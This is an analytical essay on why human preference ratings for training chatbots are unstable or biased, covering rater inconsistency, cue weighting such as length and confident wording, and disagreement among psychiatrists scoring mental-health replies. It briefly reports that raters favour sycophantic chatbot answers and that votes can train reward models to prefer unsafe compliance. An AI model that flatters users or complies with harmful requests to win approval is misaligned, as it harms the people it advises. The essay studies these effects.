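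Raters can repeat their own scores consistently and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people scored pairs of chatbot responses from 1 to 5 for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. Each person saw three pairs a second time with the sides swapped, which gave 24 repeats on each scale. They gave the same score in 19 of 24 cases for meaning and 18 of 24 for form, and never moved by more than one point. Yet Krippendorff's alpha between raters was only 0.33 for meaning, compared with 0.61 for form.

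In the lens model, raters who repeat their own scores this closely but disagree with each other are probably using different rules or cues. The repeats may also have matched partly because they came in the same sitting, sometimes only a dozen items later. If most scores for meaning fell within a narrow range, that would also make exact repeats easy and alpha low. Two raters' scores for meaning were within a point of each other 81.5% of the time, which fits that explanation.

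### The claim that a fifth of harm labels would flip

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings do not record a preference at all. Their figures on unstable ratings come from two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

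Raters rarely scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such repeats in PRISM where one person's scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Because the team selected these cases for their large gaps, we can't use them to estimate how common such gaps are.

No rater in PluriHarms scored the same request twice, so the team compared scores on seven pairs of similar requests. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 240 of 673 comparisons. But the team considered only three of the pairs equivalent, and roughly 100 of the 240 differences were on the other four pairs and in the direction the team thought correct. The three equivalent pairs are more informative, and 16.7% of their comparisons differed by more than 30 points.

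According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests and moves mean ratings by over 13 points. These results do not come from repeated items. The team sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each rater

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance in random groups of the rater's scores}}$$

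A ratio near 1 means that a request's theme does not help predict the rater's scores. This is weak evidence that the rater is unstable, because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests at many levels of harm. A careful rater should score a question about preventing self-harm far below a request for self-harm methods, and scoring two requests on the same theme so differently raises the ratio.

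The appendix also implies that removing raters has smaller effects. The 13-point difference is between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The team estimated the flips by drawing five raters at a time. Majorities drawn from the more consistent half differed from those drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Majorities drawn from the less consistent half differed from those drawn from all raters on 11. Adding the two counts gives 28, or 18.7% of 150, which is probably the source of the headline figure. Most of the requests were borderline by design, so a small shift could flip a majority.

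However, the half with lower ratios gave higher harm scores (the correlation between ratio and mean score was −0.65), so a developer who keeps only low-ratio raters also makes the labels stricter. The analysis does not show whether the stricter labels are more accurate.

### Why the answers change

Some people answer questions even when they have no opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and explain that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of their 44 PRISM cases as non-attitudes, including all 18 that involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk. They classified cases partly by type of content, so this pattern illustrates their theory but is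 not a test of it.

In other cases people care about the question but form a preference only when asked. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. One PRISM rater scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which thought comes first. Constructed preferences can also shift with small changes in the question. People choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than about a 10% death rate, and they sometimes choose A over B but score B higher.

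If raters form their preferences while answering, they may not hold on to them for long. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot responses and then explain their choice on a new page. For each person, four of these pages secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

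Nobody in Wu's experiment chose twice. The page also showed only one response, so some participants may have forgotten the text. The result still weakens the common safeguard of asking raters to justify their choices, because a rater can give a fluent reason for a choice they never made.

Carelessness explains some changes. Two PRISM raters each gave two scores to a chatbot reply that only repeated the user's words. One gave 47 and then 1, and the other 91 and 50. The higher scores suggest that the raters had not read the reply when they gave them. But the hate-speech raters changed a quarter of their labels even though they had passed every attention check. Such checks catch people who read nothing, but a rater can pass them and still skim a difficult item. Screening raters by background looks no more promising, since age, education, politics and similar traits hardly predicted Ghafouri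 and colleagues' measure of inconsistency.

Near ties can lead even a careful rater with a clear opinion to choose differently the second time. When two answers seem almost equally good to the rater, a slight change in mood or attention is enough to reverse the choice.

### Which items produce unstable answers

Raters repeat their own answers most consistently on items with a definite rule. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When the same word sequence came up again weeks or months later, the expert's labels matched more than 99% of the time. The 64 recurring sequences were formulaic phrases, so agreement would probably be lower on less routine sentences.

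Expertise did not produce the same consistency on an interpretive task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert had invented the scheme and applied it three times to each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same function one step earlier or later than before, which looks like near ties between neighbouring categories. Only one person took part, but the same reader made both kinds of judgment on the same texts over the same intervals, so neither the reader nor the interval can explain the difference in agreement.

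A task's reputation for objectivity is a poor guide to whether raters will repeat their answers. In *Consistency is Key*, raters repeated 72.6% of their labels when judging whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually treat as an objective question, and 74.4% when judging offensiveness, which they usually treat as subjective.

Disagreement between raters is a better, though imperfect, sign that individual raters will change their answers. In the hate-speech study, the texts that divided raters also tended to be the ones on which individuals changed their minds (correlation 0.62). *Consistency is Key* proposes diagnosing an item by measuring both agreement between raters and each rater's consistency over time. If raters disagree but each is consistent, they probably hold different views. If they are also inconsistent, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. The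 idea is sensible, but in its first test, two researchers classified the items by hand and their classifications did not predict the agreement scores. The researchers also had trouble agreeing with each other on the classifications.

### When an unsteady choice is still useful

A rater who changes their mind may still have a weak preference worth learning. Suppose a rater prefers A on 75% of occasions. The chance of making the same choice twice is

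$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

The Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models allows for a rater who looks unreliable because their answers vary. If a rater chooses A over B 75% of the time, the formula scores A 1.1 points higher. In the memory study, if every changed answer was a reversal, 59% agreement on the slight preferences implies an underlying preference of about 71%. For the strong preferences, the underlying preference is about 85%.

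That reading assumes that every pair in a group has the same underlying preference. The 59% would also appear if participants had firm preferences on 17% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. Two rounds of ratings are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, which would take at least four judgments of each pair. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a weak preference can be worth training on, but argue that this doesn't apply when the rater has no preference, or when the choice depends on something the model should not learn, such as the wording of a request or the order of the answers.

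The weak-preference reply therefore holds when a real leaning exists and the variation around it is unrelated to such features. Pooling many ratings then reveals the leaning. In the hate-speech study, majority labels stayed the same 88.4% of the time, against 74.5% for individual labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects preferences about where ads appear in chatbot replies, reports a reliability of about 0.97 between random halves of its data. But both halves came from the same interface, so a bias that the interface gave everyone would appear equally in both.

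In PluriHarms, changes in individual raters' scores averaged out for one pair of similar requests but not for another. The first pair asked in two ways how to find security flaws in an app. Although 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, the average scores were 48 and 49. The second pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. A similar share of raters, 24%, gave widely different scores, but the averages were 80 and 65. Perhaps raters saw a real difference in danger that Ghafouri and colleagues missed. If the requests are equivalent, though, the 15-point gap comes from the wording, and adding more raters would measure it more precisely but not remove it.

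## Which features of an answer sway raters

Raters who judge consistently and can see all the evidence can still be wrong if they give too much weight to features such as confident wording or heavy formatting. In the lens model, this appears as low matching ($G$).

To calculate $G$, researchers need to know how strongly each cue sways raters and how well it predicts the criterion. Large datasets of human choices can provide the first measurement, but few studies of AI outputs have made the second. Many published "biases" are therefore preferences that nobody has compared with a criterion.

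### Recovering cue weights from choices

The usual method adds coded features to the Bradley–Terry formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied it in 2024 to votes from the public comparison website later renamed LMArena:

$$\ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = (m_A - m_B) + \sum_k w_k d_k$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the overall strengths of the models that wrote the two answers, $d_k$ is the difference between the answers in feature $k$, such as length, and $w_k$ is the weight of that feature. The strengths matter because a wordy model may also be better in other ways, and the weight on length would otherwise include the effect of those other qualities. Length had the largest weight, well ahead of headings, bold text and lists. The three researchers warn that length could still be a proxy for quality they did not measure. For example,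 an answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be better.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the lens model explicitly in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They analysed 29,347 chatbot replies that 1,396 people had scored for PRISM, and compared only replies to the same prompt. With other features equal, a reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Similarity to the prompt added 3.7 points and lists and headings added 1.9, while refusal language lowered the score by 2.1. Cautionary phrases made no detectable difference.

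These text measures are crude. The one for informativeness counts numbers and capitalised words, so part of the effect attributed to length may come from information that the count misses. The criterion side of the lens model has no data because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody independently checked the replies for accuracy. Even with model identity and display order included, the features explain only about a quarter of the variation in scores within a prompt.

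Asking raters about their priorities does not replace this analysis. Participants had said how much they cared about seven broad qualities, such as factuality and creativity, but their relative priorities did not predict how much weight they gave to length. Concrete requests were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. However, most participants held only about six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.02.

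### Confident wording and unnoticed errors

An early experiment measured both sides of the lens model. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo first had one group of crowd workers mark errors in 900 outputs and another group score the same outputs for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and much more than factual errors did.

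The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 of the outputs, and the researchers checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Outputs in which crowd workers marked factual errors | Outputs in which the researchers did |
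|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In cautious answers, crowd workers marked factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive answers they did so less than a tenth as often. In lens-model terms, assertiveness was a misleading cue, because the assertive answers contained more errors but the crowd workers marked fewer. They may also have missed complex language as a cue. The researchers found fewer errors in complex answers, but the crowd workers marked errors at nearly the same rate whether or not the language was complex.

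The link between assertive wording and actual errors is much less certain than its effect on raters. Judging from the percentages, the researchers found factual errors in roughly 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, a gap that chance could produce. It is safer to conclude that assertive wording made crowd workers report fewer errors, with no sign that assertive answers contained fewer.

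The instructions told crowd workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, where much of the evidence was available. The workers may sometimes have relied on first impressions instead. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer written for a different prompt, the raters correctly marked it as irrelevant but also marked it as less factual. The error rates are out of date because the models are from 2023.

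### Features that nobody listed in advance

A regression on coded features can find only the preferences that a researcher thought to code, so *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to propose the features. The researchers convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second model tests the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop features whose descriptions fail. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature changes the chance that raters prefer an answer, holding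 the difference in length constant.

The features improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as a reward model did when predicting raters' choices. For 60% of the explanations that raters wrote, at least one feature active in the pair of answers matched the reason given, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results.

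| Who chose | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena users | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena users | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's 2022 crowd workers | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Anthropic's 2022 crowd workers | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM participants | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
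| PRISM participants | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment raters | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit users | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The same feature could help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely among Anthropic's crowd workers. The groups also saw different questions and candidate answers, so this does not prove that their tastes differ. A weight can also mislead when read out of context, as the sustainability result shows. Three-quarters of those raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that they rejected the green advice because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could learn to mark down sustainability even where a user asks about it.

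The figure for formatting may also be too high. Movva and colleagues did not account for which model wrote each answer, so their regression may have attributed to formatting some of the raters' preference for stronger models that happen to use more of it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did account for the model, and found that formatting mattered much less than length on the same website.

On LMArena, the feature with the largest effect was refusal, which users voted against. In the examples where this feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the second. These votes may be perfectly accurate if the criterion is what the user wanted, since the user had asked for the content, but they are wrong if it is a safety policy.

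Movva and colleagues adopted the second criterion and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 such pairs. They then trained a small reward model on the data and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% with the corrected data, and the other scores did not detectably change. The "+37%" in the paper's abstract is this gain of 37 percentage points. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original votes had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The model trained on the corrected data still got more than half the questions wrong, and the test did not measure how a chatbot trained with it would behave.

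For refusals, then, the benchmark supplies an outside standard. For the other features, the study measured only the raters' side.

### When a preference for length is a bias

A preference is a bias only relative to a criterion. If the cues are uncorrelated and on a common scale, $G$ depends only on how well the two sets of weights line up:

$$G = \frac{\sum_j \beta_{e,j}\,\beta_{s,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \beta_{e,j}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \beta_{s,j}^2}}$$

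Suppose a rater gives length three times the weight of accuracy on every task. If the task is to choose the better broad overview, and length and accuracy should count equally, $G$ is 0.89. If only accuracy should count, $G$ drops to 0.32. If extra length makes an answer slightly worse, so that the correct weights are −0.3 on length and 1 on accuracy, $G$ is 0.03.

In real tasks, whether a longer answer is better depends on the criterion. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), 94.5% of the facts in AI-written biographies were correct at 100 words, but only 90.5% at around 500. Length is therefore a mild warning sign if the criterion is the share of statements that are true. But if the number of statements grows in proportion to the number of words, the longer biography contains almost five times as many true statements and almost nine times as many false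 ones. That makes it more useful to a reader who wants coverage than to an editor who has to catch every error.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) used questions with known answers to test how the length of an AI's explanation affects people's judgment of whether its answer is correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

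People adjust the weight they give to an answer's length depending on what they ask. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues analysed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, and found a weight of 0.33 for length overall but only 0.16 when the user wanted to look up a fact. It makes sense for length to matter less in those cases, but we can't tell whether 0.16 is still too high without checking the answers.

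In *SciArena* (2025), length had a weight of 0.14 in researchers' comparisons of answers about scientific literature. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. When they also accounted for citations and for content that appeared in only one of the two answers, the effect of length was too small to distinguish from zero. The apparent preference for longer answers may therefore be partly a preference for the extra content.

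A complete analysis would measure, on the same items, both how valid the cues are and how judges use them. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this for AI judges that had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers based on short word sequences separated the two kinds of text well, but the judges' answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. The texts therefore contained valid cues that the judges misused, though this result doesn't show how people would weight those cues.

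### Citations, polish and agreement

A citation is a valid cue if the source supports the claim. Miroyan and colleagues had an AI system check this in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported their claims had a weight of 0.29 in users' votes, and irrelevant citations had a weight of 0.27. Users therefore rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The check covers part of the criterion's side, since it compared claims with the cited pages but did not establish whether the answers were right.

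The researchers who voted in *SciArena* did favour correctly attributed citations. Hou and colleagues found that these voters also preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations in total. Their expertise may explain the contrast, but the scientific questions may also have given them more reason to read the sources.

The evidence on polish is mostly about how raters respond to it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users of the company's comparison platform preferred richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that people may read a delay as a sign of careful thought. By contrast, two people in *Judging the Judges* (2026) chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time over 30 pairs, which is too few to rule out no preference. Clear headings may make instructions easier to follow, so formatting can be a valid cue to readability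 without indicating whether the instructions work.

Raters also like answers that agree with them. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about personal conflicts as higher in quality, yet those answers made them less willing to repair the conflict. Agreement predicts immediate satisfaction well, but it is misleading if the developer wants advice that helps people mend relationships. Training can amplify such preferences, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes this effect for a slight bias towards longer answers.

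### What raters believe about the model

A rater's choice can also depend on something outside the output, such as how reliable they believe the system is. Suppose one video shows a self-driving car taking a fast road along a cliff, another shows it taking a slower road inland, and the car arrives safely in both. A rater may prefer the first if they think the system drives perfectly, but the second if they expect it to make mistakes.

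Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some people a video of a car driving well and others a video of it crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than people who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small. If you pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is more likely than the other to be the more cautious, by 31 percentage points.

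Neither group differed detectably from the control group. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants and the answers in which they were extremely confident. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that beliefs can shift preferences, but it doesn't reliably show how much they do so in ordinary rating work.

The study with people measured only how raters chose, because it had no outcome to show which drive they should have preferred. Dandekar and colleagues measured outcomes in a simulation, where an agent that sometimes moved at random crossed a grid with a goal and two cliff squares. They trained the agent on artificial preferences that assumed different amounts of random movement. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −8.5 on average after training on preferences that assumed perfect control, and −7.4 after training on preferences that assumed the true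 figure. When it moved at random a tenth of the time, assuming perfect control gave the better result, 3.1 against 1.5. The value of a bold route as a cue depended on the agent's skill, but an accurate belief about that skill did not always produce the most useful preferences.

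## When qualified raters apply different standards

When two raters each score the same items consistently but disagree with each other, a developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether one of them is mistaken, they hold different values, or they interpreted the question differently.

### Disagreement in principle and in practice

Kenneth Hammond began using the lens model to study disputes in 1965. He proposed that people can clash without having opposed motives, because they rely on different information or weigh it differently. In 1966, Hammond, Wilkins and Todd studied how well people in a dispute learn to understand each other's judgments. Dhami and Olsson (2008) trace this research in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*. In this research, people disagree in principle when their rules for making judgments differ, and in practice when they apply their rules inconsistently.

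An agreement score alone cannot distinguish raters who apply different rules from raters who apply the same rule inconsistently. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.30. By the two-rater form of the lens model equation, they could share one rule and each apply it with a consistency of 0.55, or they could use different rules that correlate at 0.37 and each apply their own with a consistency of 0.9. Having them score the same answers again would help. If their errors are random and the analysis includes every cue they use, each rater's two rounds of scores will correlate at about 0.30 in the first case and 0.81 in the second.

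In a typical experiment, researchers trained two people to use different rules for the same task, then had them judge new cases and discuss each one until they agreed on a joint answer. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer found that the pair's rules grew more alike, but their separate judgments still conflicted almost as much as before. People gave up their old rules faster than they learned a shared one, so they became less consistent. Pairs also agreed less when the cues predicted the outcome poorly, again because they applied their rules inconsistently and not because their rules differed.

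People in a dispute are often wrong about its causes. Doherty and colleagues describe a re-enactment of the negotiations over a three-month strike at Dow Chemical in 1971. Negotiators from both sides judged 25 possible contracts, and the weights they said they gave to wages and other issues did not closely match the weights implied by their judgments. They also confidently misjudged their opponents' priorities.

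### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of expert disagreement about AI safety. The team wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, and collected 360 replies from four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and discussing practice ratings.

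The table gives the intraclass correlation for a single rater, Krippendorff's alpha, and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
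| Empathy | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.27 | 0.13 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Researchers usually call an intraclass correlation below 0.40 poor, and all eight are below 0.40. Agreement was clearly worse than chance on only one factor, Boundaries.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned those topics. But in the paper's own figures, disagreement was marginally higher for replies about hallucinations than for those about suicide. Scores lay 0.60 points from the panel's average for replies about suicide and 0.46 for those about ADHD, a gap of only 0.14 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26).

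In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most whether the reply would lead the user to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make the user close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed that a reply suited to one cultural community could be wrong for another. The researchers conclude that the three hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that more training or discussion would not produce genuine agreement.

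### How much of the disagreement is principled

The boundaries scores are the strongest evidence of a steady difference between raters, because random error could not produce their pattern. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

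However, a clearer scoring guide might have removed much of this disagreement without any psychiatrist changing their philosophy. A score of 4 on boundaries requires a "clear role statement" and, where warranted, a recommendation of professional care. A score of 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply that has no disclaimer, makes no diagnosis and sends the user to a doctor fits neither description. Psychiatrist C apparently scored such replies by the missing disclaimer, and Psychiatrist A by the referral. If the psychiatrists' job was to apply the designers' standard (what Coyne calls extension), C's reading was closer to the written guide.

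The harm scores raise another doubt. Jafari and colleagues interpret Psychiatrist C's high scores for harm as a sign that C saw more danger than the others, which would fit a uniformly strict outlook. But in the published guide, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. On that scale, C judged the replies safer than A or B did, and the strictest judge of harm was B, not the safety-first A. Either the guide or the interpretation has the scale backwards, and whether C was strict about harm depends on which one is wrong.

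The negative alpha also doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders. If one rater gives everything a 4 and another gives everything a 2, alpha is close to −1 although neither has ranked anything. The intraclass correlation for boundaries is small but positive, so the psychiatrists' rankings agreed slightly. The researchers point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so this is little evidence of opposite rankings.

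The intraclass correlation also falls when replies are similar in quality, and most of these replies scored well on harm. If the replies had differed twice as much in severity and the psychiatrists had disagreed by the same number of points, the correlation for severity would have been 0.48 instead of 0.19. Overall, scores lay only about half a point from the panel's average. This is somewhat reassuring about the psychiatrists, but less so for developers, whose models may also produce mostly acceptable replies that raters struggle to tell apart.

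Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their scores were. Brehmer's results suggest that inconsistency may be another reason they disagreed. In his experiments, weak clues made people inconsistent, and a single reply gives only weak clues to what will happen to a patient. He also found that people could disagree as much as before even after their rules had converged, so disagreement after a 90-minute training session does not prove that the psychiatrists held different philosophies. Inconsistency cannot explain the large differences in average scores for boundaries and empathy, but it could explain much of the disagreement elsewhere.

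The interviews only modestly support the researchers' reading. They took place after the psychiatrists had finished scoring, and the psychiatrists, like the Dow negotiators, may have misdescribed their own rules. The study also had only one person per outlook, so it cannot separate the effect of an outlook from that person's habits.

Some of what looks like a conflict of values may be a disagreement about facts. Psychiatrist B expects a cold reply to drive people away from help. The study can't test this because it has no patient outcomes, and B remarked that there is "no blood test for a good response". A study that followed users could test it, and if B turned out to be right, A might start marking cold replies down for safety reasons. If the psychiatrists agreed on the likely outcomes but still disagreed about, for example, how many people a chatbot may put off to prevent one serious harm,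 that would be a difference of values.

### Safety labels from the public

With three raters, one person's habits can dominate the results. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After they removed 19 people for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe.

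A safety expert at the company also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the public majority's on 34% of conversations. On 30% only the expert label was unsafe, and on 4% only the majority's was. Random errors mostly cancel out among 104 people, so this imbalance suggests that the two groups used different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. The experts also wrote the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a policy that the public raters knew only through the questions. The experts' labels are the better guide if the criterion is that policy, but they are irrelevant if the criterion is what the public considers unsafe.

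The public raters also disagreed among themselves. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, offer a way to check whether such disagreement follows group lines:

$$\text{group association} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

A value above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To test whether chance could produce the result, the researchers shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times and recalculate. They found groups whose views differed significantly from those of other raters in both the DICES ratings and a set of labels for offensive posts. The choice of groups matters. An earlier analysis that Prabhakaran and colleagues cite found that safety ratings hardly differed by race or gender alone, but did differ between combinations of the two.

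Which group agrees most also depends on how agreement is measured. Aroyo and colleagues found that, among racial groups, Latino raters agreed with one another most on a chance-corrected measure, while white raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer.

Agreement within groups gives some reason to keep disagreement in the data. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a set of tweet labels with an overall kappa of only 0.25. The researchers did not attribute this to poor work, because many demographic groups agreed closely among themselves while differing from the majority. But members of a group can also agree because they read an unclear question the same way. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design. Their own quality check shows the difficulty, because it treated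 giving every conversation the same label as one sign of poor work, and Psychiatrist C came close to doing that on boundaries for a clear reason.

### Disagreement that comes from the question

Raters can interpret the same word differently. One may call an answer "helpful" because it is informative, another because it is emotionally supportive, and a third because it gives steps to follow. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that showing these raters the same items again will not reveal the problem, because each rater applies their own meaning consistently. They argue that a developer might adapt the model to different users if raters' values differ, but should rewrite the question if raters interpret it differently.

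The format of a task could also determine which items people dispute. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two students judging each pair. The students scored each answer from 1 to 5, and on another occasion they chose the better answer in each pair and said how much better it was. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

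Students agreed to a similar degree in both formats, with kappas of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices (this version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses). But the items that strongly divided them were mostly different in each format. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets of items and chance would give roughly 0.11. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

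The data don't fully support that conclusion. Nobody judged the same items twice in the same format, so we can't tell how much the disputes would have changed anyway. When only two people judge an item, a moment's carelessness by either can create a dispute or hide one. The same student's preferences matched across formats for 60% of pairs and reversed for about 12%, with ties making up the rest. Ordinary inconsistency could explain a good part of the mismatch. The study does show that a list of "ambiguous" items from one format is a poor guide to which items people will dispute in another.

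### Keeping disagreement or resolving it

Jafari and colleagues want developers to keep expert disagreement in their data and to ask experts to state their outlook before they begin. They see averaging the experts' ratings as a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes a system will make and who bears the risk. For example, a chatbot with strict boundaries may discourage people who have little other support, while a lenient one may leave users confused about its role. They also worry that long discussion would make experts conform to one another without improving their judgments.

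The case for resolving disagreement is strongest when an organisation needs a single rule. Doherty and colleagues describe how US federal investigators set different fines for identical violations by trucking companies. In a series of meetings, the investigators judged a set of cases separately, and facilitators fitted a rule to each person's judgments. The investigators were surprised by how much they disagreed and had not known that they weighted the criteria differently. After several rounds and a field test, they agreed on a common rule, which the agency built into software for all its investigators.

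Doherty and colleagues object to treating such differences in weighting as noise, since they often reflect honest differences of opinion. Yet they also helped the investigators settle those differences. These positions are compatible up to a point, because the agency learned from the disagreement which decisions its rules had left open. But an agency has the authority to decide what a fine should be, whereas agreement among psychiatrists would not establish which chatbot replies keep patients safe.

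More data could show whether the psychiatrists' boundaries scores differ because their standards differ or because the question was faulty. A researcher could replace the single score with three questions: whether the reply says that it comes from an AI, whether it makes a diagnosis, and whether it should have reminded the user that it was not a professional. The psychiatrists would answer them twice, several weeks apart. If they agreed about what the reply contained but disagreed both times about whether it needed a reminder, their standards really do differ. If the disagreement disappeared, the original question was at fault. If individual psychiatrists changed their answers between rounds, they may have no settled standard.

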